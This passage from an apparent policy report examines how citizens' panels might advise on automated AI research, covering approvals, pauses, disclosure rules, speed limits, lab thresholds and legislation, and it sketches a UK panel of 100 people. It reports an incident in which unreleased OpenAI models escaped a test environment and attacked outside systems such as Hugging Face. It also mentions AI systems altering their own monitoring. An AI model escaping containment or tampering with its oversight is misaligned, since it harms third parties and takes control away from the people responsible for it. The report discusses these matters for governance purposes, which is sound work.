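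| Diagnosing an incident | Very small | Minutes to weeks | Nearly all | Labs, evaluators, regulators | Poor |
| Reviewing a lab's conduct | Large | Months | Much, but evaluators can summarise it | Legislatures, regulators | Good if a rule already existed |

### Approvals and pauses

In 2024 an international group of scientists proposed a red line against AI that improves itself, or other AI, "without explicit human approval and assistance". Mindermann, McGurk and colleagues (2025) point out that the criteria for meaningful approval are still unclear. Bodkin and colleagues argue that approving AI's work without understanding it is meaningless. On the scale behind Anthropic's 26% figure, a person supervises, corrects and approves Claude's output but doesn't have to understand it. A lab could therefore comply with the wording of the scientists' rule while its staff approved changes they couldn't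 explain.

Citizens could say what approval of a change to the next model has to involve. They might want a named employee who can explain each change and refuse it without harming her career. This resembles the choice in Cambridge, where residents decided whether one class of experiment could go ahead under certain safeguards. Citizens would have to answer early, because a lab that has already built its research around unsupervised agents would lose more by giving them up.

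Pauses are a harder fit for a citizens' body, because they work best when rivals stop too. Anthropic writes that a meaningful pause would need several leading labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to verify that the others had stopped. It considers training runs far easier to hide than missile silos.

A company that pauses alone decides what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who judges whether those conditions are met. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, as IFP recounts. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then imposed a two-week halt on reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, for the latest models it meant to release. In August its largest planned run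 was still on hold while it gathered evidence that its safeguards worked, and OpenAI itself would decide when that evidence was good enough to restart.

OpenAI rates dangerous capabilities as High or, above that, Critical, but its written threshold did not settle whether the July attack counted as Critical. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the attack did not count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. The article also raises the possibility that the threshold requires a more severe flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. Anthropic has had similar trouble with its threshold for AI research. In February, Anthropic (2026) admitted that concluding a model had not reached it required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

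A citizens' panel could not have settled the dispute about OpenAI, which depended on the technical severity of the attack. But it could have recommended beforehand who should decide, such as a regulator, a court or a board of outside evaluators. Members would have had to weigh independence against expertise, which requires almost no secret evidence.

A citizens' body could also choose whether a pause lapses or continues if the adjudicator hasn't decided after, say, 60 days. If it lapses, the lab gains by delaying its evidence, but if it continues, an overcautious adjudicator can keep the lab closed by doing nothing. The choice depends on which mistake people think is worse. They should make it before any pause begins, because afterwards the lab would be losing money every week and pressing for an answer.

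### Disclosure and speed limits

Deciding what labs must disclose means weighing the public's interest in knowing what they do against security and trade secrets. The rules have to cover systems that nobody outside the company can use, since 17 of the 25 researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the strongest research systems to themselves. This is already happening to some extent. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that an unreleased model scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview.

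Citizens can judge what labs may keep secret without learning the secrets. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, gives four main reasons for redacting the company's risk reports: legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. A panel could rank these reasons. It might agree that a lab should hide details that would help attackers, but want an inspector to see anything the lab withholds as a trade secret.

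A speed limit involves much more technical work. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals from a group of AI forecasters, includes four very different ways to slow down:

- Labs stop improving their models for a time, for instance by having to spend all their computing power on serving customers.
- Labs spend at least 70% of their computing power on customers and 25% on safety research that they publish.
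- Labs use only models that finished training at least nine months ago to help with AI research.
- Independent assessors estimate each lab's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government requires the lab to keep it below a ceiling, such as 1% a month.

The group prefers the last option if governments could run it well. Under a ceiling of 1% a month, if three labs each ran the maximum risk for 18 months and the risks were independent, the chance of a catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99^54, or about 42%. Under a ceiling of 0.1%, it would be about 5%. The group compares its figure with American aviation rules, which allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Once someone has calculated these risks, citizens are as entitled as anyone to say which are tolerable. But they can't check whether a lab's true risk is 1% or 10%, and the assessors might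 not be able to either.

A citizens' panel asked to limit the speed of AI progress would first need the unit of speed explained. In an example from Anthropic, a normal year multiplies a model's effective computing power by nine, through more computing and better algorithms. Doubling that rate would bring two years' growth in one, a factor of 81, while a limit of one and a half times the normal rate would allow a factor of 27. A panel choosing between 27 and 81 would mostly be guessing. It would do better to state how much risk it accepts, and for what benefits, and then see what limit the experts derive from that.

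Citizens could also say what labs should do with the resources that a limit frees up. IFP suggests either spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safer, and people can reasonably disagree about which matters more. OpenAI has proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company does not specify the exact threshold.

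### Incidents and conduct

OpenAI's monitoring rules show why citizens can't diagnose an incident. After the most serious kind of alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. A full investigation takes longer but still requires specialists.

Citizens are better suited to reviewing conduct afterwards, although experts have to report first. For example, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked a possible large acceleration before research became fully automated. Citizens could not easily have found that gap, but they could use such a review to judge whether the company had been too willing to take a risk. Anthropic already commissions a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. A citizens' panel could add a judgment of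 whether the outcomes were acceptable, which that review does not cover.

### The labs' own thresholds

Under Anthropic's policy, a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a comparable cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. METR's October estimate for Anthropic was close to a doubling, though from a somewhat different baseline. Its wide uncertainty range suggests it would be hard to tell when a lab had crossed the threshold.

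Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on each risk report and on any plans that depend on it. The report has to explain why the benefits justify the risks, which is largely a value judgement. A citizens' panel could offer a second opinion on that judgement.

However, the policy gives such a panel no role. Outside reviewers need significant experience evaluating dangerous AI capabilities, which rules out almost anyone chosen by lot. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, approves the reviewers and can request a review. The trustees could ask citizens for a separate opinion, but the company would not have to follow it.

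The policy also changes quickly. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026 and reworded the threshold for AI research in two of them. The July version clarified that the threshold does not apply if AI makes research dramatically faster but other factors keep the overall pace constant. A panel that began in February and reported that autumn might have spent months discussing an outdated definition.

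A citizens' body that recommended a pause would now find less support in Anthropic's commitments than it once would have. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic now commits to delay mainly when it has a clear lead or when its competitors all have strong safety measures, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

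OpenAI may offer a better opportunity because it is revising its rules. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, and an internal group of company leaders recommends which ones to use. OpenAI said in August that it would update the framework and intended to involve outside organisations. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique of the current version, points out that in the report on GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only risk category with no outside evaluators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a chapter on input from external experts but none on input from the public.

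### Laws and the United Nations

GovAI notes that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act built on the labs' frameworks. This helps explain why the American laws mostly make companies publish and follow their own rules. A panel that wanted a stricter threshold would have to persuade either the company to change its threshold or a legislature to replace it.

Since January 2026, California law has required the companies it covers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of which companies and models it covers, after considering outside views. A citizens' panel could send its advice to the department, though these definitions are only a small part of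 the subject of automated AI research.

The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). That leaves more than a year to ask citizens what the auditors should look for, such as whether staff understand the research they approve. Neither law requires a state to consult citizens chosen by lot.

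The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). The AI Act also created an advisory forum with seats for civil society, and the Commission has run citizens' panels on other subjects. But The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the Act's exemption for research covers testing inside the labs. If they are right, the Commission could act on citizens' advice about released models but not about many of the systems doing the research.

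The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to everyone but has no power over labs. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes it as a platform for discussion and invites written submissions from civil society, so a panel could send in its report. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), the next session, on 3 and 4 May 2027, is expected to work towards common understandings on priorities, though including every country makes agreement harder. A panel commissioned in December 2026 could report in time if it worked as fast as South Korea's, but not if it took 14 months like the French convention.

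None of these laws or forums limits how fast a lab's models may improve or requires a lab to get permission before AI systems direct its research. A panel that wanted either rule would be asking a government to create a new power.

### A panel of 100 people

Suppose the British government is drafting a bill that would require a licence for the most automated kinds of AI research. The bill would affect at least one leading lab, Google DeepMind, which is based in London. The government wants a panel of 100 people to answer this question: "Under what conditions, if any, should a company let AI systems direct AI research without human approval of each step?"

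The minister in charge of the bill and the House of Commons committee on business and technology would convene the panel together. Climate Assembly UK reported to committees that could not make policy, and a minister acting alone could quietly ignore the panel's findings. An independent oversight board would approve the final briefing and publish a log of changes to it. The timetable assumes a budget and a contractor are already in place.

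| Week | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before the start | The government publishes the draft bill and any options it has ruled out |
| 1 to 5 | Organisers write to 10,000 addresses, draw 100 members and finish the briefing |
| 6 | Members spend four days learning the subject |
| 8 | Members question witnesses for four days |
| 11 | Members write and vote for four days |
| 12 | The panel publishes its report |
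| 20 | The government's reply is due |

Members would serve about 84 hours, with pay and a legal right to time off work. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, it would grow by a factor of about 1.6 by the time of the report and 2.2 by the time of the reply.

The panel would hear ten witnesses. Two would expect automated research to be fast and beneficial, two would expect it to be fast and dangerous, and two sceptics would expect it to be slow. The other four would be an evaluator who has worked inside a lab, an engineer who reviews AI-written code, and two witnesses the members choose. Half the members would hear the sceptics first, and the other half would hear them last.

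The evidence would include the published figures with their uncertainty ranges. Evaluators would answer written questions about confidential data without revealing the labs' methods. Members would also try the job in question, to learn how easy it is to approve something they don't understand. They would read the log of an agent doing a small research task and approve or reject each step, one of which would contain a planted error.

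Members would answer with a rule, voting separately on what AI may decide, what must stop the work and who judges. They could also answer "under no conditions". For example, they might let AI systems choose and run experiments if an employee can explain every change that reaches the next model, but forbid the systems to set their successor's goals or alter their own monitoring. The report would give the votes and the reasons on each side. With 100 members, the margin of error on a 60% vote is about ten percentage points, so ministers should not read much into a narrow majority.

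The government would have to accept, change or reject each condition within eight weeks. It would either name the clause it had altered in the draft bill or answer the members' argument for altering it. It would also ask labs working in Britain to reply. The committee would question the minister in public, and the members would return a year later to grade what had happened.

The four tests for meaningful advice would go differently:

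1. **Was the question open?** Only partly. Bodkin and colleagues cite Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, as placing the company at a stage where people step in only when something goes wrong. Human approval of each step has therefore already gone from much of the work. Whether AI may set the direction of research is still open, and the briefing should make that distinction on the first day.
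2. **Was the answer the members' own informed judgement?** Probably, if the two halves of the panel gave similar reasons despite hearing the witnesses in a different order. Nobody has tried this with automated AI research, so the organisers should also check what members understood.
3. **Did it reach someone with the power to act, in time?** The report would arrive while the bill was still a draft. But Parliament has no power over research in California, and Google could move some of DeepMind's work there.
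4. **Did it change the decision, or the reasons for it?** The draft bill would give outsiders something to compare with the final law. Climate assemblies suggest that most recommendations would change little, though a specific condition might help officials who already wanted it.

In Britain, the panel would most likely fail the third test. An American panel could pass it, since Congress has authority over most of the leading labs and AI Futures Project thinks the government could, with little preparation, require them to slow down. But Congress doesn't customarily respond to citizens' panels, and President Trump sees AI as a race to win, so an American panel would probably fail the fourth test.
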